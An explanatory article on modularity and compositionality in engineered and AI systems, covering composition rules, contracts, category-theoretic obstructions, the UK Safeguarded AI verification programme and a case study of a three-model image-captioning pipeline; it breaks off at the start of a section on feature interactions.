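# Modularity and compositionality in AI systems: when the properties of parts determine the properties of the whole

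## What modularity and compositionality mean

A modular system consists of parts that people can make, replace or reuse separately and that connect at defined points. A desktop computer is modular because its owner can swap the screen or the memory without changing the rest. Compositionality is narrower and concerns one property of a system at a time. A property of a whole is compositional when the same kind of information about the parts, together with how they join, determines it. The computer's mass is compositional because it is the sum of the masses of the parts. Its security against intruders is not compositional, because an engineer can inspect every component, find no fault in any of them, and still assemble an insecure machine.

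Both ideas are older than modern AI, and they apply to it because AI systems have parts at several scales. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers that each work on the output of the layer before. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the layout, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to act over many steps. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program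 might search the files, edit one, run the program, read the error message and try again.

### Modularity in engineering and in deep learning

The engineering idea of modularity owes much to *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), an essay on complex systems from molecules to empires. Simon observed that the parts of many such systems form clusters, with strong interactions within a cluster and weak ones between clusters. He called these systems nearly decomposable. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature becomes nearly uniform within each room after several hours and throughout the building after several days.

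Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values of r_ij fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and no value outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. In a system with such a table, each cluster behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in the aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. This is a small piece of compositional reasoning, but it covers only temperature, and it is more accurate the smaller ε is. A division into parts that suits one property may not suit another, since walls that stop heat may let sound through.

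Simon also used a story about two watchmakers to explain why clustered systems are so common. Tempus and Hora each build watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds his from stable subassemblies of about ten pieces, so when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon roughly estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Both men make very fine watches, so Hora's advantage lies entirely in how he assembles them.

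*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists the results alphabetically. In the first design, each processing step is a module, and every module depends on how the lines are stored in memory. In the second, one module handles storage, and the others can get characters only through it. If the programmers later decide to pack the characters differently, they have to change every module in the first design but only the storage module in the second. Parnas called this principle information hiding, meaning that each module hides a design decision from the others and reveals as little as possible about its inner workings.

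The two designs could yield the same program once assembled. They differ in the descriptions people work from, which determine how easy the program is to change or understand. Parnas listed the expected benefits of modular programming as shorter development time, the freedom to change one module drastically without changing others, and the ability to study a system one module at a time. He did not list a guarantee that the whole system will work, and he remarked that the usual examples of problem systems were "highly-modularized programs".

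A module's interface is the part of its description that other modules may rely on while ignoring its internals. Britton, Parker and Parnas gave a stricter definition in *A Procedure for Designing Abstract Interfaces for Device Interface Modules*, which came out of redesigning the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. They defined the interface between two programs as everything each programmer must assume about the other program to show that his own is correct. This includes much more than names and data formats, such as what the values mean, the order in which events may occur, and what happens when something goes wrong. In one draft interface for the sensor that measures altitude and airspeed, the module signals a hardware failure but keeps returning the last valid altitude when another program requests it. A programmer who knew only that the module returns a distance could write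 a cockpit display that shows a stale altitude as if it were current.

A specification defines, for any input, whether a component's behaviour is acceptable. For example, a sorting routine's specification is that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in sorted order. An inspector judges the component against its specification, while neighbouring components rely on its interface.

In deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers, the word "modular" is used much more loosely. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) found no universally agreed definition. Researchers share the idea that a modular thing can be divided into sub-entities, but they attach different properties to it. Modules may be autonomous, meaning that they interact little; they may specialise in one function; or people may be able to reuse, recombine or replace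 them. Some of the surveyed work takes a network that sorts inputs into many classes and splits it into one yes-or-no module per class, which researchers can then recombine into a new classifier without retraining. That comes close to what Parnas had in mind. Specialisation alone does not, because a group of units can specialise in one task and still be impossible to separate from the rest of the network if later layers have adapted to its exact output. *Modularity and Compositionality* (2026), a personal research page, examines the visible parts of current AI systems, from the repeated blocks inside a language model to the tools and controllers around it, and considers whether they have stable meanings and compose predictably. It concludes that they do so partly and only sometimes, for reasons nobody fully understands.

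### From Frege's principle to properties of systems

Compositionality began as an idea about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the usual statement, that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the expression's meaning. Philosophers often call this Frege's principle, after the logician Gottlob Frege, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats Frege's writings as precedents for the modern form. In Frege's logical language, "Caesar" and "Gaul" refer to a man and a place, and "conquered" refers to a function that takes two objects and returns true or false. Applying the function to the two objects gives the truth-value of "Caesar conquered Gaul", which depends on nothing else about the words.

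Compositionality can be tested by substitution. If "perspires" and "sweats" mean the same, then swapping them in "Sally perspires" must not change the sentence's meaning. If it does, the meaning depends on something besides structure and word meanings. But a language can pass this test without having a rule that covers new sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* describes a code in which "le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "le chat pue" that the skunk eats. This list is itself a function from parts to meanings, but it doesn't help anyone interpret a fourth sentence. A stronger definition therefore requires a procedure that works out the meaning of the whole in finitely many steps, though even that puts few limits on how strange the procedure may be.

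Reich (2018), in *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality*, carried the definition over to engineered systems. Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the parts, comp for the operation that joins them, and α for the property of interest. The property is compositional if there is a function comp_α such that

α(comp(S₁, …, Sₙ)) = comp_α(α(S₁), …, α(Sₙ)).

This means an engineer gets the same answer by measuring the property on the assembled system or by measuring it on each part and combining the results. For mass, comp_α is addition. Reich calls a property emergent if no such function exists, and security is one example.

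The exchange test shows why security is not compositional. Suppose one program writes customers' records to a shared folder, which is safe as long as no outsider can read the folder. Another program publishes that folder on the web, which is safe as long as the folder holds nothing private. A reviewer could reasonably pass either program alone, but together they publish the records. If we exchange the publishing program for one that the reviewer would also pass but that publishes a different folder, nothing leaks. Both programs are judged secure in each case, but only the second pair is secure together, so the verdicts on the parts do not determine the verdict on the whole.

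An emergent property in this sense can still be easy to calculate. Reich's other example is the resonance frequency of an electrical circuit made from a resistor, a coil and a capacitor. None of the three has a resonance frequency of its own, so the property does not meet the definition, but an engineer can easily calculate it from their resistance, inductance and capacitance. Behaviour of the whole is emergent when it does not follow from the chosen descriptions of the parts. Chen and Crilly (2016), in *From Modularity to Emergence*, similarly treat complexity in general as a feature of how people describe a system and of whether that description serves their purposes. A richer description of the parts can sometimes mean that the behaviour is no longer emergent. In the folder example, it would help to record what each program assumes about its surroundings, which is the idea behind contracts.

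### Verifying, testing and composition rules

Simon pointed out that, in complex systems generally, inferring the properties of the whole is not trivial even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Someone who has to vouch for a system therefore needs to know more than that the parts determine the whole. They need a composition rule, which is a proved statement of how to compute, or at least bound, a property of the whole from the parts.

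Testing a component means running it on some inputs and checking the results against the specification. Verifying a property means establishing, by a mathematical proof or an exhaustive check, that it holds for every input the specification covers. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years. A proof can cover them all at once, but it doesn't cover anything important that the specification leaves out.

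Engineers can verify a large system in two ways. They can prove a property of the assembled system directly, which is called whole-system verification, or they can verify each part against its own specification and then use a composition rule to infer that the whole system has the property. The second approach is attractive when the parts are small, when many systems share them, or when engineers want to replace one part without repeating the entire verification.

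### Hedges on compositionality

Jules Hedges, a theoretical computer scientist, made the broadest case for working this way in "On compositionality", an essay in Hedges's doctoral thesis, *Towards compositional game theory* (2016). A version later appeared as a blog post. Hedges argues that designers should build a system by composing smaller subsystems, and should reason about it by following the same structure. A programmer, for example, understands single statements, then the blocks that combine them, then the functions that combine the blocks. At every level, the behaviour of the pieces and the way they combine determine the behaviour of the result.

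For Hedges, interfaces make this possible. Compositionality is the ability to keep working with an object "after intentionally forgetting how it was built", and the interface is whatever one still remembers. An oil refinery's designers know a pump by its high-level behaviour, and a software engineer can use an office computer without knowing how the university pays its electricity bill. Interfaces stay at about the same level of complexity as systems grow, so a programmer can call a million-line module as easily as a single statement. Hedges suspects that interfaces and compositionality are the same thing.

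On this account, emergent effects are the opposite of compositionality. For example, scientists understand single neurons well but groups of neurons poorly. In game theory, a lone player picks whatever maximises their own payoff, but with two such players it can be very hard to predict which of several stable outcomes they will reach. Hedges proposes describing each component by its behaviour in every possible environment as well as in isolation. Each player's description then already includes the behaviour that seemed to emerge from the pair, because it covers the case where the environment contains the other player. This makes the description larger, since it must cover surroundings that the component may never meet.

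Hedges also claims that compositionality is strictly necessary for working at scale, because without it a technique that solves one problem may be no use for a problem ten times larger. This seems too strong, since brains are large and work well, and neurons are on Hedges's own list of non-compositional examples. The argument better supports the claim that people can hardly understand or design a large system piece by piece if their knowledge of the pieces does not carry over to the whole.

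The line between compositional and emergent is also less sharp than the essay's main contrast suggests. The programming-languages weblog Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018) discussed "leaky abstractions", interfaces that expose details they are meant to hide, and added that habits of use matter as much as a language's design. For example, Linux kernel programmers can use a notoriously disruptive kind of jump without the usual problems because they follow a strict coding style. Hedges grants that compositionality comes in degrees. The example of the well-ordered university is hard to reconcile with Simon's remark that an organisation's formal hierarchy exists only on paper, while the real one has many other connections.

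### Three uses of the word

So far "compositional" has described properties of systems, such as mass, and languages, such as Frege's. Researchers also apply it to the behaviour of a reasoner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television", which almost any English speaker understands at first hearing. The natural explanation is that the listener works out the meaning from familiar words and grammar. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that one has met only in other combinations.

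These uses are easy to confuse, but one can apply where another does not. The code with the barking dog and the dancing cat is compositional as a language, in the weak sense, though no learner could extend it to a new sentence. A machine that looks up its answers in a long enough table could pass any fixed test of new combinations without having a compositional representation, meaning internal states in which separate pieces stand for separate things and combine by rule. A reasoner that handles new combinations without error might still be part of a larger system whose security nobody can work out from the security of its parts.

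Two disputes about AI depend on this difference. Engineers and safety researchers disagree over whether guarantees about an AI system's components can provide guarantees about the whole system, which is a dispute about properties of systems. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers disagree over whether neural networks can learn to reason compositionally. That dispute is about representations and behaviour, and about systematicity, the way some abilities to understand seem to come with others.

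## The case for building guarantees from parts

Compatible components can still form a system that lacks a property each of them had. In *Generative AI Systems*, Tomczak (2024) gives compatibility as the basic rule for joining components. One component's outputs must be legal inputs for the next, both in form, such as the data type, and in meaning, so that both components use a variable for the same quantity. A language model that sends a database a well-formed query meets this condition even if the query is for records the user has no right to see. People who want to build guarantees from parts therefore also ask for a composition rule, which is a way to derive a property of the whole from properties of the parts. Tomczak writes that designers can check properties of a whole system by verifying them for its subsystems, but this works only for properties that have such a rule.

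Replacing a part raises the same issue. Tomczak calls a new system a refinement of an old one if it keeps all the old functionality and gives the same outputs on every value the old one handled. Two image classifiers with entirely different internals can meet this condition if they always assign the same classes. Tomczak's other example is weaker. It replaces the sigmoid, one of the simple functions inside a network, with the ReLU, whose range of outputs includes the sigmoid's and more. The next layer can accept the new values, but for an input of 2, the sigmoid gives about 0.88 and the ReLU gives 2, so a trained network would generally compute something different after the replacement.

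### The cost of checking everything at once

A proof about the assembled system is as good as a proof built from parts, and it needs no composition rule. The objection to whole-system verification is that it can take too much computation. If a system has ten parts and each can be in ten states, the whole can be in 10¹⁰ joint states, while the parts have only 100 local states between them. An eleventh part multiplies the number of joint states by ten but adds only ten local states. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion." A program that examined a million joint states a second would finish the ten-part system in under three hours but would need about three million years for a twenty-part system.

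The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking parts separately. Many joint states never occur, and verification programs can often treat huge groups of states together. Checking a part also means considering everything its neighbours might send it, and somebody still has to show that the parts' contracts fit together. The numbers describe how the two tasks grow, not how much time an engineer would save.

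A whole-system proof also covers only one exact version of the system. After any change, engineers have to redo the proof, or at least work out which steps still hold. If they verified the parts separately, they need to recheck only the part they replaced.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann cites HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, as a precedent. Its formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), held up when testers attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter, over a long period. Ammann adds that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with system size. HACMS is good evidence that verified parts are worth having, but weaker evidence that security composes, because an attack on a helicopter tests the whole machine and does not show how its parts' guarantees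 combine.

### What an interface has to record

Whether a composition rule exists depends on what people record about each part. A small network shows this. Part A has the one-way links a→p and q→r, and Part B has p→q and r→b, so the two parts share the points p, q and r. Each link is a permitted flow of data, a is a confidential database, and b is a public website. A reviewer wants to know whether anything in the database can reach the website.

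The natural left-to-right review of the parts misses the route a→p→q→r→b, which runs from A into B, back into A, and into B again. For A, the reviewer records which shared points the data at a can reach, which is only p. For B, the reviewer records which shared points lead to b, which is only r. No shared point is on both lists, so the combined record contains no route from a to b. The reviewer never recorded A's link from q to r because it starts and ends on the same side of A.

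The fix is to record reachability among all of a part's boundary points, whichever side they are on. A's record then contains a→p and q→r, and B's contains p→q and r→b. The reviewer merges the two records and adds every connection made by following one entry after another, including a→b.

That procedure is a full composition rule because it can be proved correct. Any path between boundary points in the assembled network crosses from one part to the other only at shared points. Cutting the path at those crossings leaves pieces that each lie inside one part and run between two of its boundary points, so every piece is in the record. Conversely, every entry stands for a real path, so a chain of entries does too. The rule works for parts of any size. A could have a million internal points, and its record would still cover only four boundary points. The record is longer, however, with up to twelve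 ordered pairs for A, compared with at most three in the left-to-right version.

So reachability in the same network is compositional under one interface and not under another, depending on what each interface records.

### Lax and strong functors

The left-to-right failure comes from *Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023), which uses a network with the same failure to illustrate a more general theory. The paper uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps that preserve them. A functor is one of those maps, and here it assigns a description to every system in a way that respects how systems relate to each other.

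Write P(f) for the description of a system f, and "f ; g" for f joined to g. There are then two ways to describe the joined system. One can describe it directly, as P(f ; g), or describe the parts and combine the results, as P(f) ; P(g). When descriptions are things like lists of connections, which can contain one another, three cases matter:

- P is lax if P(f) ; P(g) is always contained in P(f ; g).
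- P is oplax if P(f ; g) is always contained in P(f) ; P(g).
- P is strong if the two are always the same.

Puca and colleagues explain in plain language that a lax functor lets people derive information about the whole from information about the parts, an oplax functor lets them derive information about the parts from information about the whole, and with a strong functor each determines the other. Left-to-right reachability is lax, so everything in the combined record is true of the assembled network, but the record may be incomplete.

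The direction of the gap matters to anyone who has to vouch for a system. A lax record can show that data can get from a to b, because any route in it is real, but it can't show that data cannot get there, and most safety claims have this second form. For those claims, an error in the opposite direction is tolerable. For example, if one step takes at most five seconds and the next at most seven, the two in sequence take at most twelve. This sum may overestimate the true worst case, because the inputs that slow down one step may not slow down the other, but it is never too low.

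Puca and colleagues repair their example by changing the part instead of the record. They merge p and r within A, so that data from a reaches both and the combined record agrees with the network. This helps a designer who can rewire the system, but an auditor who has to take the system as it is can only choose a better record.

They also classify the gaps, so that people can describe a failure as well as detect it. Their reachability example has exactly one obstruction, the missing route. *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Capucci, 2025) describes the two basic kinds of gap. In one, the whole has behaviours that do not follow from the descriptions of the parts, as in the data leak. In the other, different behaviours of the parts become the same behaviour of the whole. For instance, an owner of two shops who looks only at their combined takings cannot tell a day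 of 3 and 4 from a day of 2 and 5. A gap can also be useful. In quantum mechanics, two particles can be in a joint state that no pair of separate states produces, and Puca and colleagues point out that this failure makes entanglement available as a resource.

Bumpus, Capucci and colleagues (2024), in *Failures of Compositionality*, ask whether such failures can also be measured and repaired. In the failures they study, data attached to overlapping pieces of a system agree on the overlaps but don't combine into data for the whole. Suppose each team on a project records the single unit of length that its program uses. If one team records metres, another records feet, and their programs share no variables, the records don't conflict, but no single unit describes the whole project. They measure this kind of failure with cohomology, a standard mathematical measure that is zero exactly when the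 failure never occurs. A standard construction then replaces the description with the nearest one whose data always combine. In the example, the new description records one unit for each connected piece of the project. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the measure of failure can be assembled from the pieces. Their theorem covers a fairly special class of mathematical descriptions, and nobody has yet shown that the descriptions engineers use for AI systems belong to it.

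### Generative effects

Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, call surprises of this sort generative effects. In their example, an official combines the views of two local authorities on a contagious disease. One authority might know that an infected person has met a third person, and the other that this third person has met someone vulnerable. If each authority reports only whether the infection could pass from the infected person to the vulnerable one, both report that it could not. Pooling their raw data first would show that it could.

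In symbols, let A ∨ B be the system that contains all the connections in A and B together with those that follow by chaining them, and let Φ be true when the infected and vulnerable people are connected. With false counted as less than true, and "∨" between truth values meaning "or",

Φ(A) ∨ Φ(B) ≤ Φ(A ∨ B),

and in the example the left side is false while the right side is true. Φ is quite well behaved in another respect, since adding connections to a system can never turn it from true to false. It just discards something that matters later. Fong and Spivak note that the only way to fix this is a more detailed observation that includes the third person, which is the same remedy as recording all the boundary points.

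*Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019), which considers both cascading failures and contagion, includes a model in which combining two systems can produce a cascade that neither produces alone. Each node in a network has a threshold and fails once at least that many of its neighbours have failed, so a node with threshold 0 fails at once. When two systems interact, each node takes the lower of its two thresholds. In an example with three nodes in a line, the first system has thresholds of 1, 1 and 1, and no node fails because nothing starts the process. The second has thresholds of 0, 2 and 2, so only the left node fails. The combined thresholds are 0, 1 and 1, and all three nodes fail. Someone who had recorded only the final failures in each system would have predicted that only the left node would fail.

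Adam and Dahleh define a generative effect as occurring when observing the combined system gives a different result from combining the separate observations. They stress that the effect depends on what information the observer chooses to keep, so it is not a property of the system. An observer who keeps everything, or nothing, will never see one. But keeping everything means verifying the whole system, and keeping nothing provides no guarantees, so the practical problem is to find a record small enough to save work and detailed enough to settle the property in question.

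Such a record may not exist. Adam and Dahleh expect that, for contagion and cascades, any property that composes neatly will be too weak to be of much use. They therefore extract additional mathematical objects from each system, which encode its potential to produce new effects, and use these to link the whole to its parts. This method is still compositional, but it has to describe much more about each part than the property people care about.

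### Chaining contracts

Contracts are a practical way to enrich the record. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component gives when the assumption holds. Write (A, M, G) for the claim that whenever the input to component M satisfies A, its output satisfies G. If M₂ receives the output of M₁, the sequential rule of assume-guarantee reasoning is:

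from (A, M₁, I) and (I, M₂, G), infer (A, M₂ after M₁, G).

The proof is that if an input satisfies A, then M₁'s output satisfies I, and because that output is M₂'s input, M₂'s output satisfies G.

Suppose a company wants to publish summaries of its case files. M₁ is a filter that removes personal names from any English document. M₂ is a language model whose summaries contain no personal names if the source text contains none. Here A is "the document is in English", and both I and G are "the text contains no personal names". The rule then guarantees that summaries of English documents contain no personal names. If the company later buys a better summariser, it only has to check that the new one meets the second contract. The guarantee doesn't cover French documents, which is clear from the written assumption.

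Most of the thought goes into choosing the middle condition I, which must be weak enough for a filter to meet and strong enough for the summariser to rely on. M₁'s guarantee may be stronger than M₂'s assumption, but not weaker. If a filter guarantees only that it removes the names on a fixed list, the rule does not apply, even if the filter meets that guarantee perfectly, because the summariser needs a stronger one. The rule also requires that M₂ receive nothing except M₁'s output. If the summariser can also read the original file's title, a name can bypass the filter without either component breaking its contract.

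Contracts would also have prevented the earlier leak through a shared folder, because an engineer comparing the two programs' contracts would have seen the mismatch before connecting them. All of this assumes that someone can find and check contracts for the components, which is far from obvious for neural networks, and that the guarantee covers everything that matters.

### Assumptions that run in a circle

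In a sequence, each contract relies on the one before it. Many systems have feedback, though, so each component's assumption is about the other's behaviour. Checking both contracts is then sometimes, but not always, enough to conclude that both guarantees hold.

Suppose two processes both start by outputting 0, and at every later step each outputs whatever the other output one step earlier. Each satisfies the contract "if the other never outputs 1, I never output 1". Induction proves that neither ever outputs 1. Both outputs are 0 at the start, and if both are 0 at one step, both are 0 at the next, because each copies the other's previous output.

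Each process also satisfies the contract "if the other eventually outputs 1, I eventually output 1". By the same circular reasoning, both would eventually output 1, but in fact they output 0 forever.

The two properties fail in different ways. If "never outputs 1" fails, then at the first step where it fails, some process must have output a 1 without having received one, which its behaviour rules out. "Eventually outputs 1" never fails at any particular step, because a 1 could still come later, so there is no first failure from which to derive a contradiction. Computer scientists call the first kind a safety property (nothing bad ever happens) and the second a liveness property (something good eventually happens). This technical sense of "safety" is much narrower than the one in "AI safety".

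Even for safety properties, the induction depends on details that are easy to overlook. It requires the right starting values, because a single 1 at the start would circulate forever. It also requires the delay, because if each process had to match the other's current output instead of its previous one, two constant streams of 1s would satisfy both descriptions as well as two streams of 0s. A circular argument for a liveness property requires more, such as proof that one process will act without waiting for the other, or a quantity that falls at each exchange and cannot fall forever. For example, if two monitoring programs each raise an alarm only after receiving the other's, neither will ever raise one, but a careless circular check would still pass them.

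### Guaranteed Safe AI and Safeguarded AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed bringing proofs of this kind to AI under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. As Tomczak summarises it, the proposal combines an AI system with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its environment; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces an auditable certificate of whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If a language model translates programs from one language to another, for example, the specification can require that the translated program works correctly, while the world model limits the inputs it may receive and defines what an attacker can do.

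The proposal does not depend on dividing the AI system into parts, since a verifier could in principle treat it as a single block. But every such proof must at least compose the system with its world. The world model supplies the assumption, and the specification supplies the guarantee. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the world model, and people will have to assemble a model of anything as complicated as a power grid from parts.

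The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since mid-2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to Ammann, the programme originally set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". AI then advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement began to look less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million set aside for it to mathematical tools. ARIA (2025) said in a November interview that the team now expected many of the AI capabilities it had planned to develop to arrive soon by default.

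ARIA also announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would not go ahead with a planned second round of projects on physical systems and would concentrate on cybersecurity. According to the same page, David Dalrymple, who had led the programme, became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. The programme originally aimed to verify AI systems. As a result of these changes, much of it now concerns using AI to verify other software and hardware, although Ammann still wants its modelling languages to cover neural networks that control physical equipment.

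The programme has kept its commitment to composition through these changes. It needs to model systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, which engineers currently describe in many incompatible languages. Ammann's "bet", as the plan calls it, is that category theory can provide a common foundation, because circuits, program structures and many other models are all diagrams in the same mathematical sense. The intended products include operators for joining models and a library of results about what composes. Ammann also wants a database of proofs in which new facts can be added without rechecking all the old ones.

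Part of the plan relies on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. AI can search for a certificate, and a small trusted program can check it. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs, showing that the system settles down. The link between certificates and contracts is a current research topic, and Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on composing Lyapunov functions through assume-guarantee reasoning. Ammann also raises a problem that the mathematics leaves open. A team that builds on a component verified by another team needs good reason to believe that the proof is about this component and not some other version of it.

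By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed several of the theory projects as closed and others as active, including those led by Capucci, Myers and Hadzihasanovic. Funding for cybersecurity projects was open on a rolling basis. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its size shows that a public funder takes the compositional approach seriously, but most of the results that would justify the investment are still to come.

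### Composing safety evidence

Most of what developers know about their AI systems comes from tests, and some researchers want to compose that evidence as well. In the 2026 conference paper *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes attaching a machine-readable record to every dataset, model and tool. Each record lists a property, its measured value, the method of measurement, the evidence and the conditions under which the property holds. Software then applies a set of rules to compute records for the assembled system. When a component changes, the software recomputes only the records that depend on it, and it blocks any release that violates the developer's policy.

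The framework's rules are stipulations, and some are sounder than others. In Zhao's main example, a chatbot looks up answers in a collection of 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the developer adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

If accuracy means the share of documents that are correct, and no document is in both sets, this is arithmetic and always holds, so it is a real composition rule for accuracy.

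Zhao's rule for combining two models that vote is less reliable. For models with robustness 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests the minimum, 0.6, as a conservative value for the pair. Suppose these numbers are the shares of the same ten test images on which no permitted alteration can fool the model. The first model is then robust on eight images and the second on six, and they may have only four in common. The vote is certain to be right on those four, but on the others the models can disagree, and the result depends on how the system breaks ties. The two records alone therefore support a guarantee of only 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. The pair may well do better, but nobody can promise 0.6 without knowing which images each model is robust on, and Zhao's records do not include that.

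Some of the framework's steps are closer to new measurements than to composition. For example, a dataset may come with a record saying that it contains no personal information. After training, Zhao replaces this record with a score for how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in its training data. That seems right, but the developer gets the score by attacking the trained model, not by applying a rule to the dataset's record.

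The chatbot's truthfulness is even harder to guarantee. Zhao makes it depend on two other records, one for the accuracy of the documents and one for how reliably the system retrieves the right ones. In Zhao's formula, a valid claim of truthfulness implies that both have been verified. A guarantee built from parts would need the converse, that accurate documents and reliable retrieval imply true answers. The converse is false because a language model can be given the right document and still misreport it.

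## The case for judging the assembled system

Assume-guarantee reasoning needs a contract for every component, and writing a contract requires defining acceptable behaviour. Developers often use machine learning because they can't define it. For example, no one knows how to write rules that separate good descriptions of photographs from bad ones, so developers train a model to imitate descriptions that people wrote. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) argues that learned components therefore have no specification in the traditional sense, which undermines the usual way of building a large system from parts.

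For many tasks, people disagree about whether a single output is correct, and even where they agree, nobody expects a model to be right on every input. A sorting routine that gets one list wrong has a bug, but an image classifier that gets one photograph in a hundred wrong may be very good. Its 99% accuracy is an average over a set of test examples, so the designer of the next component can't tell from it which outputs to trust. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) write that learned components often work as black boxes, "the opposite of composable abstractions", so safety methods that depend on compositionality do not directly apply to them. On this view, there are often no guarantees about the components to combine, and people have to judge the whole system in the surroundings where it will run.

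### Three models that write a caption

The main example in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* is a system that writes captions for photographs, which Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). It has three models. A visual detector with a vocabulary of 1,000 words lists those that might apply to the photograph and scores each one. A language model, much simpler than today's, turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one. The interfaces are clean, and separate teams could build, test and replace the three models.

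The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender in it. The detector had wrongly listed "blender", but with a score of only 0.57. The language model had used the word in an odd sentence, but ranked that sentence 108th of 500. The reranker had picked the sentence despite its low rank, but none of the leading candidates was much good. An engineer with the budget to improve only one model would not know which to choose, because no specification sets the score below which the next model should ignore a word.

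Another photograph shows a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector's list wrongly included "computer", and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Nushi and colleagues then made the detector's output perfect by correcting the list and giving every remaining word the top score, but the caption got worse. It now described a person in glasses holding the bear. They explain that the language model rated a bear wearing glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them.

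To find out how often this happens, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct the models' outputs for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrections back into the running system and had workers rate the resulting captions.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
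| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities did not help, and the drop of seven captions in a thousand may be chance. The correction brought no benefit because the language model, even when given a correct verb, sometimes wrote sentences such as "A woman holding an office". The system's designers had also wrongly expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker.

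On average, improvements to the parts of this system nearly added up, which is more encouraging than the teddy bear example. Correcting the detector, language model and reranker separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, and correcting all three together gained 29.1. But the researchers learned this by running the assembled system, and they had no rule that would have predicted it or that would carry over to another system.

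### A program that computes taxes

Kästner and colleagues contrast the captioning system with a program that prepares tax returns. One module calculates a person's taxable income, another calculates the deductions, and a third writes the return. Every return is either right or wrong. To find the faulty module, an engineer checks whether each module's output is correct for the inputs it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income module. Kästner and colleagues say that repairing a module should never make the system less correct, although it may expose bugs elsewhere that the old fault had hidden.

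Suppose the income module reports $1,000 too little and the deductions module misses a $1,000 deduction. The two errors cancel, and the person's return is right. If an engineer repairs only the income module, the return becomes wrong, much as the caption did. The difference is that a check against the specifications now shows that the deductions module is at fault, and once all three modules meet their specifications, every return is right. In the captioning system, correcting all three models still left about one caption in eight unsatisfactory. One photograph showed a guitar, for example, and "guitar" was not in the detector's vocabulary.

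Kästner and colleagues concede that ordinary software rarely has full specifications either. Most programmers work from informal documentation that covers only part of a component's behaviour and often omits side effects. Programmers can usually write a fuller specification when a dispute arises, but nobody can write one for what makes a caption good.

Dividing the task is also less necessary in machine learning than in ordinary software. People divide software because they can't hold all of it in mind, but a learning algorithm can adjust millions of numbers at once. Some entrants in the same captioning competition trained a single model for the whole task. Research on self-driving cars is similarly split between systems such as Baidu's Apollo, which combined 18 models, and single networks that turn sensor data directly into a steering angle.

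### Feature interactions

Well-specified components that work separately can also behave unexpectedly together, which software engineers call a feature interaction. The subject became popular in the early 1990s, when telephone networks were adding features from many manufacturers. The standard example is a busy line on which call forwarding and call waiting are both set to handle the same incoming call.

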